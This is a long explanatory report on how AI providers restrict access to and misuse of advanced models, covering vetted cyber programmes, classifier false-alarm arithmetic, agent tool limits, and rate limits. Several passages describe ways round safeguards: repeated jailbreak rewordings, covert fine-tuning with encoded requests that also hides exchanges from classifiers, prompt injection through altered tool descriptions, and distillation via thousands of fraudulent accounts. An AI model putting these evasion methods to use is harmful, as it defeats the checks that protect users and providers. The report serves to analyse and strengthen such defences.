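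A good argument for Anthropic's choice of partners is that when the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who would never pass an access check. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It estimated that, for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them, which wider access to the model only partly helps with.

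In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. It said it couldn't yet release them generally because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards.

The two companies' methods have since become more alike. In October, Anthropic replaced the single access level of its *Cyber Verification Program* with three tiers and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Its newest restricted model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is still available only to vetted organisations.

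### The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

For a short time in 2026, the U.S. government helped decide who could use a new model. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) put the group at roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI hadn't publicly named. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved them one by one.

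An executive order from earlier that month had set up a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Quartz (2026) pointed out that a list of approved customers went further than this process. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent staff to Washington to answer questions. The restriction to approved customers ended in July.

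OpenAI complied, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. The company said it had agreed because doing so seemed the surest way to a wider release within weeks. In OpenAI's own tests, the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and it fell below the company's critical threshold.

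The objection is reasonable, although OpenAI's own programme also keeps tools from some defenders. A short delay to test a model with uncertain abilities can be justified. A list of 20 customers is harder to judge when neither their names nor the reasons for choosing them are public. Outsiders can't tell whether officials picked the organisations that most needed protection, the ones least likely to leak access, or the ones they knew.

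### Access for biologists

AI companies have begun similar programmes for biology, but these depend more on applicants' institutions. OpenAI asks applicants for its biology programme to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on behalf of the proposed users, and the research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* covers selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. In describing the programme, OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can considerably hinder some researchers doing beneficial work.

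Anthropic was further behind in August 2026. The head of a university laboratory could get a Claude plan for the whole group by verifying their position, but verification didn't unlock the more capable models for biology. According to Anthropic, its Fable models blocked professional questions on biology and drug development, so biologists and chemists had to use the less capable Opus models. The company was working with the U.S. government on a programme to let life scientists use its Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants.

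Relying on institutions makes sense for biology, where a laboratory may already have safety officers and rules about who can handle what, whereas a security researcher can do useful work alone with a laptop. The possible harm is also greater in biology, and as in the invented example, a provider that fears more damage per harmful answer can tolerate fewer mistakes in its checks. However, a competent scientist without a suitable employer has no obvious way to get access.

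### People who are wrongly kept out

Any check will reject some honest users. Wybitul warns that certificates may not exist in every country and suggests that providers work with regional authorities and review some applications by hand. Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI removed some individuals' Blue access after finding a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, without promising approval. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

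People can benefit from a model without having access to it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme in which approved security firms use the models on their customers' behalf. The firm keeps the access, and it agrees with the customer on which systems it may test. A hospital with no security researchers could get help this way if it can pay for it, but the programme doesn't help an independent researcher who wants to examine a popular program.

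Wybitul argues that verification leaves nobody worse off, which would also answer the complaint about exclusion. But this is true only while the rules for unverified users stay the same. Once a provider has a tier for professionals, it can restrict the standard version further and tell anyone who complains to apply for the professional tier. An assessor can test for this by sending the same harmless security questions to the standard version before and after a new tier opens.

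### Privacy, stolen accounts and insiders

Identity checks connect a real name to everything a person asks. For a security firm, the record may include unfixed flaws in its clients' systems, which would be valuable to a thief. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and analysis tools that show patterns of use without exposing individual conversations. Providers can't delete all these records, though, because a verified account that nobody can review would also be attractive to thieves.

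OpenAI's physical keys are a strong defence against account theft because the secret in the key can't be copied off the device, whereas a fake login page can capture a password. But the key's owner can still sell access, or log in and let someone else use the keyboard. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak or build it into products for outsiders. For GPT-6 Cyber, restricting internet addresses makes it harder to pass access to a stranger elsewhere. Identity checks also raise costs for account farms, which open accounts in bulk, though a $2 check won't deter anyone who expects to make thousands from an attack.

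Malicious insiders are harder to exclude because they meet the criteria for access. The dishonest employee at the invented security-testing firm would pass every check. OpenAI requires customers to confirm that their work is authorised, but this employee could do so falsely. The firm can reduce the danger by giving access only to staff who need it and specifying which systems each job covers. Knowing that the logs record their names should deter some people, but it won't deter someone who expects to leave the country before anyone reads the logs.

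### Who counts as a defender

Selective access gives AI companies influence over which security firms succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are partners of both Anthropic and OpenAI. A start-up that competes with them may have to wait for approval while they improve their products.

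OpenAI says objective criteria avoid arbitrary choices. Identity and account security can be assessed objectively, but OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which requires judgment and tends to favour large organisations. To its credit, the company says buying its products doesn't guarantee access.

Letting a government decide would remove the companies' commercial interest but add political interests. The GPT-5.6 Sol list was also no more open than the companies' own lists. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from business and government might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also set the rules for access and hear appeals. Until one exists, a provider could at least tell applicants why it rejected them and let someone who didn't make the decision review it.

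## Deciding what users may do: policies, filters and tool limits

A provider's usage policy sets out what people may do with its models. It usually requires security researchers to get a network owner's permission before using a model to break into the network, even if they have passed every identity check. A written rule can't block a request by itself, so the provider has to enforce it through filters, limits on tools and decisions about accounts. Some of the rule's meaning is lost in that process, and an assessor who reads only the policy won't see how the enforced rule differs from the written one.

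### What usage policies prohibit

Early policies differed widely. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman compared 30 developers' policies and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Some, such as bans on using a model to build a competing one, protected the developer's business. Developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules. Klyman warned that strict enforcement could shut out researchers and useful applications.

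Later policies still differ, even on common uses. The table compares the policies of Anthropic (September 2025), OpenAI (October 2025) and Google (December 2024).

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Permits searches for flaws with the system owner's consent | Bans breaking into another's system and malicious or abusive cyber activity | Bans malware, phishing and disruption of other people's services |
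| Political persuasion | Bans deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters | Bans political campaigning and lobbying | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes |
| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without consent and many police uses | Bans face databases built without consent and live biometric identification in public by police | Bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent |

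A consultant who asked a model to draft leaflets for a council candidate would break OpenAI's policy. Anthropic's policy would allow the same job if the leaflets were honest and the consultant didn't use the model to target particular voters. Anthropic's ban on campaign material was broader until it revised the policy in September 2025. Providers change these policies often, so assessors should record which version they used.

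### From a written rule to a closed account

The rule on permission applies to the invented security-testing firm, whose 20 employees use an agent built on a provider's model. Under the provider's terms, the firm must follow the usage policy and make its staff follow it too. The firm might tell its staff to test only systems named in a signed contract. It can check those contracts, but the provider has to rely on the firm's promise to do so.

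Next, the provider needs categories that a classifier can recognise. Anthropic described one way to create them in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025). Researchers list permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. The list might permit recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model then produces many examples of each kind, and the researchers train the classifier on them. For the security rule, a category might be "working attack code for a live system". This category leaves out whether the system's owner gave permission, because an honest tester and a criminal can ask for the same code.

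The classifier gives each exchange a score, and the provider decides what happens at each level. The system can refuse, show a warning, hold the answer for further checks or, as with Claude Fable 5, pass the request to a weaker model. A request that scores just above the cut-off gets the same treatment as one that scores far above it, unless the provider sets several cut-offs.

A human reviewer can recover some of the context from the rest of the conversation or earlier flags on the account. But the reviewer probably can't see the firm's contracts, and for some customers the provider keeps no conversations to review. Asking the firm would help, although the dishonest employee might be the one who replies.

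The last step is a warning, a suspension or a ban. If the firm doesn't send an identifier for each employee, all 20 may lose access because of what one of them did, and that person can open an account elsewhere.

A more sensitive classifier wouldn't prevent most of these losses, because the text doesn't contain the missing facts. If the firm gave the provider a list of the network addresses covered by its signed contracts, software could check each target against the list, and nobody would have to guess whether the client had agreed.

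### How often a flag is right

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. As an invented example, suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |
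| Flagged | 95 | about 50,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,949,900 |

Only about 1 in 530 flagged requests is harmful. The classifier is still useful because a flagged request is about 190 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, but how the provider can reasonably respond to a flag depends on the harm.

Blocking every flagged request means refusing 1 harmless request in 200. By the rule for blocking a whole category, this is worthwhile if a harmful answer does more than about 530 times as much harm as a harmless answer does good. That ratio is plausible for help with a biological weapon but not for insulting poems.

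If each flag took three minutes to review, the provider would need about 2,500 hours of work a day, or more than 300 full-time reviewers, to find 95 harmful requests. Banning every flagged account without review would be much worse, because the provider would ban more than 500 innocent users for each guilty one.

A second classifier can reduce the number of flags that reviewers have to check. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the true flags, reviewers would have about 500 false alarms and 90 real cases, so roughly 1 flag in 7 would be true. However, five more harmful requests would get through. The gain depends on the second classifier making different mistakes from the first.

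Looking for repeated flags also helps. If false alarms fell at random, a user who sends 20 harmless requests a day would get three or more flags on only about 1 day in 7,500. But false alarms don't fall at random. A microbiologist might set off a biology filter every morning, so a rule of three flags would catch the honest users whose work most resembles misuse.

The same classifier can give very different results in another deployment. If 1 request in 1,000 there were harmful, about 1 flag in 6 would be correct. A provider therefore can't assume that the share of correct flags on its public chatbot also applies to a specialist tool with different users.

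If a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 14 rewordings of a request has a better than even chance of getting one through. The share of attackers who fail can therefore be much lower than 95%. Blocking works much better when the provider also notices the failed attempts.

Published error rates are lower than the invented ones, at least for narrow categories. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, the classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. The system runs a low-compute check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more compute.

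With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the hypothetical service would have about 5,000 false alarms a day, and 1 in 54 flags would be correct. It would need about 30 reviewers instead of 300. But Anthropic built these classifiers mainly to block help with weapons, where forbidden content is fairly distinctive. Phishing is harder to filter because a forbidden email may be identical to a permitted one. And because attackers don't identify themselves, a provider can measure false alarms on live traffic much more easily than misses.

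### Limits on tools and actions

Unlike a filter, a limit on tools doesn't depend on judging what the user intends. The biology tutor became riskier once a fraudster with a teacher's password could use it to email every parent. The firm could instead give it a tool that only sends reports in a fixed format with no links. The teacher would pick a pupil, and the tool would look up the parent's address itself. A stolen password would then be of little use for asking parents for money.

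Khoo and colleagues recommend separate roles and permissions because they limit the damage when someone takes over an agent or it behaves unexpectedly. They treat sending official messages and making payments as distinct capabilities, and define official communication as publishing without human oversight. An approval step adds that oversight. They also expect significant risk to remain after an organisation has applied several controls.

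Asking the user to confirm a message guards against the agent's mistakes but doesn't prevent misuse, because the fraudster will click "yes". The school would need someone else, perhaps in the office, to approve messages. Even then, a person who has approved 200 ordinary reports may not read the next one carefully, so it makes sense to require approval only for unusual or irreversible actions.

Permissions on single actions also miss harm that builds up over repeated actions. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent permitted to restart a computer service. One restart is harmless, but if someone induces the agent to restart the service repeatedly, the service stays offline. The paper proposes giving each task a risk budget as well as a list of permitted actions.

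The RATION system first has a language model read the user's request and extract explicit limits, such as a named email recipient, a maximum payment or a total of three emails. RATION then assigns the request to a category of similar past tasks. It uses those tasks to set an allowlist of tools and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text processed. By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of harmless past runs stayed below.

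Ordinary software checks every action against these limits before it happens and blocks any that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool outside the allowlist. If an action would exceed a threshold, the software pauses it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold by 50% to avoid repeated interruptions.

Du and colleagues tested RATION against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a webpage or an invoice. They compared it with 13 other defences on four sets of test tasks. On DTap, the hardest set, attacks succeeded 38.7% of the time with no defence and 16.5% with RATION. When nobody was attacking, agents completed 80.4% of tasks with RATION and 80.7% without it. On the other three sets, attacks succeeded at most 1.4% of the time with RATION.

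A stricter defence that removed more tools cut attacks on DTap further, to 11.2%, but agents then completed only 29% of ordinary tasks. Few customers would keep such a product, so an assessor should ask for the completion rate along with the attack rate.

The budget itself did less than the explicit limits. On the AgentDyn set, limits on single actions reduced successful attacks from 53.7% to 22.4%, and explicit totals reduced them to 9.1%. The allowlist reduced them to 5.9% and the thresholds to 1.4%, though the thresholds also lowered the share of tasks that agents completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. In DTap's telecom tasks, adding the thresholds didn't reduce successful attacks.

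Attackers who knew how RATION worked did better. In the telecom tasks, their success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%, mostly because they altered the descriptions of tools that the agent relies on. After Du and colleagues added a step that restored the original descriptions, the rate fell to 1.2%.

These experiments assume that the user is honest, which is not true in deliberate misuse. RATION takes its explicit limits from the user's own request, so a criminal who asked the agent to attack a company would be authorising the attack. After four interruptions, a threshold also rises to five times its original level. A request that matches no known category gets every available tool and the most generous thresholds, and misuse may well be unusual enough to match none.

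The design could still help if someone other than the user set the limits. At the security-testing firm, a manager could enter the client's addresses and the permitted methods for each job, and the software could stop the agent from connecting to anything else. If the agent exceeded its budget, the software would alert the manager instead of asking the agent to think again. The dishonest employee would then need the manager's login or a false contract. Nobody has shown how well this version works, and RATION's success rates don't apply to it.

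### Limits on fine-tuning

A customer who can fine-tune a model may be able to train away its refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken refusals somewhat, so a provider has to test customers' models even if it trusts the customers.

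Microsoft's checks on the training data and the finished model catch the obvious cases but are weaker against someone who disguises the data. Halawi and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, fine-tuned GPT-4 to understand encoded requests, using examples that each looked harmless. The resulting model acted on 99% of encoded harmful instructions, and the encoding also hid the exchanges from classifiers.

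Filters outside the model are still worth keeping, because fine-tuning doesn't change them and most customers won't make that much effort. For dangerous abilities, a provider can also offer fine-tuning only to customers it has vetted and restrict it to a stated task. The tutoring firm, for instance, could submit pairs of syllabus questions and answers, and the provider could reject anything else. If a customer needs only a certain tone or format, written instructions may be enough without retraining.

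### When the customer is the Pentagon

All these limits work only if the provider can refuse a customer. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the U.S. Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) tested whether a provider could refuse a very powerful customer.

Anthropic's general policy bans using its models to incite violence or design weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion, the company had loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on the Defense Department using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

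The military had reportedly used Claude that month in the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's questions about how the Department was using Claude made officials worry that the company might try to limit that use. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. If the reports are right, Anthropic had strict rules but had to ask how its customer was using the model, so it banned much more than it could check.

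Hegseth demanded on 24 February that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, and the company refused two days later. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and three days later the Department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

Two courts have since ruled on two separate designations. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) notes that the government had barred defence contractors from all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, and calls the record justifying its actions "slim". But the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular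 AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

In the second ruling, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a different law on 25 September, by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing national security work. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", but the court pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version.

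That reasoning is a problem for anyone who relies on a provider's safeguards, because it treated the provider's ability to change its model as a reason to exclude the provider. Providers need that ability to repair their defences after a new jailbreak. A fixed copy of the model might reassure such a customer, but the provider would then have few ways to enforce its rules.

Anthropic gave up the work rather than drop its restrictions, but the Pentagon could still use other suppliers. In October, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Whether Anthropic's refusal prevented any surveillance or autonomous attack depends on the replacements' terms and safeguards. The Congressional Research Service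 notes that the Pentagon reportedly asked other AI companies for the same "all lawful purposes" terms.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as misuse. The Department wanted the law to set the limits, while Anthropic wanted to prohibit some uses that the law might permit. An assessor should record such uses separately from crimes like fraud, because a customer that considers its use legitimate has no reason to hide it from the provider and may be able to replace the provider.

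Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

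## Limiting how much users can do: rate limits, quotas and price

A provider can enforce a volume limit just by counting requests. Pupils send the biology tutor about 10 questions each on a school day. If one account sends 3,000, the provider can stop it without working out whether the messages are fraudulent, cruel or from a pupil who has written a program to do homework. Volume limits are therefore useful against misuse that filters can't recognise, such as ordinary-looking emails, but only if it takes a lot of requests, and some of the most serious misuse takes very few.

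### How the limits work

Providers usually combine rate limits, often set per minute, with a cap on how much a customer can spend each month. They measure text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words.

Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a page for developers, lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. For the Claude Fable 5 models, the lowest standard rate limits are 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. The allowance refills continuously, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may work as one request a second.

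The spending cap can restrict a heavy user much more than the rate limit does. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, a customer who used the whole output allowance would spend $5 a minute on output alone and reach the $500 cap in 100 minutes.

Limits also rise over time. Anthropic moves organisations to higher tiers based on their usage history and standing, and may start new ones on a lower "Evaluation" tier to prevent fraud and abuse. OpenAI bases its tiers on the total credit an organisation has bought, according to *Rate limits*. A total of $5 allows $500 of use a month, $100 allows $5,000, and $500 allows $200,000.

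Preventing misuse is only one reason for these limits. OpenAI also uses them to share access fairly and manage the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API to disrupt the service, which is an attack on OpenAI rather than a case of using a model to harm others. Price can serve the same purposes. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and charge for it separately until it had enough capacity.

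An assessor shouldn't assume that a company set a published limit with misuse in mind. A company that set a limit because it was short of servers will probably raise it when it gets more, even if the risk of misuse hasn't changed.

### How long a limit delays misuse

A simple formula gives the delay:

days = requests needed / (accounts × daily limit)

Suppose a provider limits each account to 1,000 requests a day. Someone who needs 1,000,000 requests would take 1,000 days with one account, but only 10 days with 100 accounts. A task that needs 50 requests would use 5% of one account's daily allowance. To stretch that task to 10 days, the provider would have to cut the limit to five requests a day, which would make most products useless.

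Volume limits work best against harms that grow with the number of requests, such as spam, mass phishing, sexual images of large numbers of people, and copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. They do little to prevent misuse that takes only a few requests, such as writing one convincing phishing letter to a parent, making one intimate image of a classmate, or finding the missing step in an attack on a computer system. Because phishing and image abuse can take many requests or few, an assessor should estimate the number separately for each misuse path.

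Extra accounts also cost money. In the next table, a false account costs $5, or $50 if the provider makes accounts harder to open, for example with an identity check. The table also includes the cost of replacing accounts that the provider bans. All the prices are invented, and they exclude the provider's charges for using the model.

| Task, with a limit of 1,000 requests a day | Accounts needed | Cost at $5 each | Cost at $50 each |
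|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 requests, accounts last 10 days | 100 | $500 | $5,000 |
| 1,000,000 requests, accounts last 2 days | 500 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| 50 requests | 1 | $5 | $50 |

An attacker using $5 accounts that last 10 days and allow 1,000 requests a day pays 0.05 cents per request. A spammer who earns 0.1 cents per message would make a profit. If the provider closed the accounts after two days, each request would cost 0.25 cents and the spammer would lose money. Cutting the daily limit to 200 requests would have the same effect, but it would also affect honest users. Neither change would deter a person who expects to make $10,000 from 50 requests.

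Charging more for the model also discourages only misuse that earns little per request. In 2023, Hazell's *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* described using OpenAI's models to write personalised phishing emails aimed at more than 600 British Members of Parliament, at a fraction of a cent each. Hazell estimated that a criminal could use Claude to write 1,000 such emails for $10 in under two hours. Criminals who personalise messages by hand must focus on the most valuable targets, and Hazell warned that cheap text would make many more people worth targeting.

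Those prices are now out of date, but even then the emails cost very little to write. At $10 per 1,000, a $500 monthly cap would have allowed 50,000 emails a month. A provider could make criminals choose their targets carefully again by charging a dollar an email, but few honest users would pay that.

Charging users any amount may also help a provider recognise someone who returns after a ban, because the provider gets their payment details. xAI, for example, reserved the image tools of its chatbot Grok for paying users.

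### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distil a developer's model without permission, which is why Shevlane suggested quotas on requests as a defence against copying.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude's abilities through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

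That is an average of about 667 exchanges per account. At Anthropic's current standard rate limits, an account could send 667 requests in under a minute. Even a cap of 100 requests a day would have delayed the average account by only about a week, and would have inconvenienced programmers whose coding tools send many requests for a single job. Some accounts were busier than average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and if there were fewer than 1,000, each handled more than 3,400 exchanges on average.

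The developers got so many accounts through proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. An attacker with a supplier like this can make the number of accounts in the formula almost as large as necessary.

Price wouldn't have been much of an obstacle either. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, 16 million answers would cost $800,000 at Fable 5's launch price for output. A spammer couldn't pay that, but a company that trains large models probably could.

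These figures come only from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies and used the post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic also argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, but it gives no example of anyone using a copied model in an attack. The evidence that a copier can spread its requests over thousands of accounts is stronger than the evidence of how much harm the copying has done.

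### A network attack for $168

A serious attack may need little volume, as a hacking test published in December 2026 illustrates. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two OpenAI models breaking into a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help. The network was the hardest AISI had built and, unlike earlier ones, had no deliberately planted way in.

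*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and used $168 of model usage, while the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, and the network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that, because of a setup error, the models also started with more internal access than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. But the models had no login credentials or internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' networks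 and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

These results don't establish how much it would cost to break into a real company. But an organisation that has bought $5 of OpenAI credit can use up to $500 a month, enough for two median runs. If a defended network took ten times as much work, the attack would cost $1,680, still well below the $5,000 a month that OpenAI allows after $100 of purchases. A spending cap low enough to prevent the attack would also prevent much ordinary programming.

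OpenAI relies on other safeguards to prevent attacks like this with the public model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Usage limits can support these refusals if they count only blocked requests. For example, a cap of three blocked hacking requests a day would slow down someone searching for a jailbreak but have no effect on most customers.

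If an open-weight model is good enough for an attack, a closed model's prices and limits don't matter. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives AISI's costs for a 100-million-token hacking test: about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and, among open-weight models, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those open models were less capable than Astra, so a closed model's limits still matter for attacks that need its extra ability.

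### Making limits harder to get round

The most useful improvement is to identify accounts run by the same user and count them as one. In the earlier example, 100 accounts could send 1,000,000 requests in 10 days. If the provider applied a single limit to all of them, the requests would again take 1,000 days. If it linked only 90 of the 100, they would still take about 91 days, because the linked group would have one limit and the other 10 accounts would have one each.

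In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. None of these proves misuse by itself, since a university may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card, and students with the same assignment may send similar questions on the same evening. A provider can reasonably slow such accounts down while it investigates, but banning them all would be hard to justify.

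The copying campaigns also spread their requests across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so a limit on the API alone would not cover all of them. Anthropic has begun sharing technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI companies, which could help them recognise the same network elsewhere.

Anthropic and OpenAI apply API limits to an organisation as a whole, so a customer can't raise its limit by giving each employee a separate access key. But an organisation may have thousands of users of its own. OpenAI advises developers to cap each user's volume over a day, week or month, and to stop or manually review anyone who exceeds the cap. It also suggests reserving bulk processing and automated social media posting for trusted customers.

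The tutoring firm could allow each pupil 100 questions a day, ten times what the average pupil asks. A fraudster with one stolen password would then need 20 days to write personalised messages to 2,000 families. Twenty stolen passwords would reduce that to a day, so the firm should also look for similar messages from different accounts.

Limits on particular topics can work even for tasks that need few requests. If unverified users could ask for only five pieces of attack code a day, a task that needed 50 would take one account 10 days, and people who never write attack code wouldn't notice the limit. But the provider needs a classifier to recognise the topic, and classifiers make errors.

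An attempt to copy a model, known as distillation, is hard to recognise from one request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to Fable 5 as distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and its answer is less useful for copying Fable 5.

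Providers can also raise limits gradually for new accounts. Suppose each account in the example could send only 100 requests a day for its first 10 days. To finish in that time, the attacker would need 1,000 accounts instead of 100, which at $5 each would cost $5,000 instead of $500. A patient attacker could open accounts early or buy old ones. Requiring a period of ordinary use makes this harder than requiring a minimum spend, because a criminal with money can meet a spending requirement at once.

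### The cost to honest heavy users

Suppose the tutoring firm used Fable 5, and each question took 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens. At the launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, each question would cost 2 cents. The school's 20,000 questions would cost $400 a day, so a firm on the lowest standard tier would reach its $500 cap on the second school day. The same amount would pay for two median runs against Zero Energy.

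A customer who reaches the cap can't use Anthropic's API until the next month, unless they get a higher limit sooner. The firm could apply for a higher limit or switch to a cheaper model, but pupils might be without the tutor in the meantime. Limits that rise slowly are especially hard on a new product that suddenly becomes popular, as Project December did after a newspaper wrote about it.

Unlike rate limits, higher prices are also unfair to users with little money. A volunteer who maintains free software may be unable to afford a model that a criminal gang can easily pay for. A provider could offer such volunteers free credit, but it would have to check who they were. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has strengthened the checks on all three.

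The description of a use case can help here because it includes the expected volume. If the tutoring firm told the provider in advance to expect 20,000 questions on school days, the provider could raise the firm's limit before launch and treat heavy traffic at three in the morning as suspicious. The firm could also divide its allowance between schools by giving each its own "workspace", for which Anthropic lets customers set a lower limit. Someone who misused an account at one school could then use up only that school's allowance, and pupils at other schools could still use the tutor.

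## A worked case: one model released as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products, using nearly every kind of control described so far. It offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers on dangerous topics, and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted cyberdefenders, with the cybersecurity classifiers removed. It also published a detailed assessment, including the tests behind its decision. Three days later the U.S. government restricted both products, seriously challenging that assessment.

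### Two products and a planned third

Anthropic released the model as two products largely because it was so good at hacking. In one test, models received a set of crashes from an older version of the Firefox browser and had to turn them into a working exploit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, until then the company's most capable public model, succeeded in 8.8%. Mythos 5 fell into the lower of Anthropic's two tiers of cyber risk, which covers models that need human input to complete large operations. Anthropic added the new classifiers anyway, so it didn't base the model's safeguards on its risk tier alone.

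Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard follows the two-stage design of Constitutional Classifiers++. The first stage is a probe of the model's internal activity, and the second is a separate language model. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests, and the user sees a notice. Requests about biology and chemistry and suspected distillation attempts also go to Opus 4.8.

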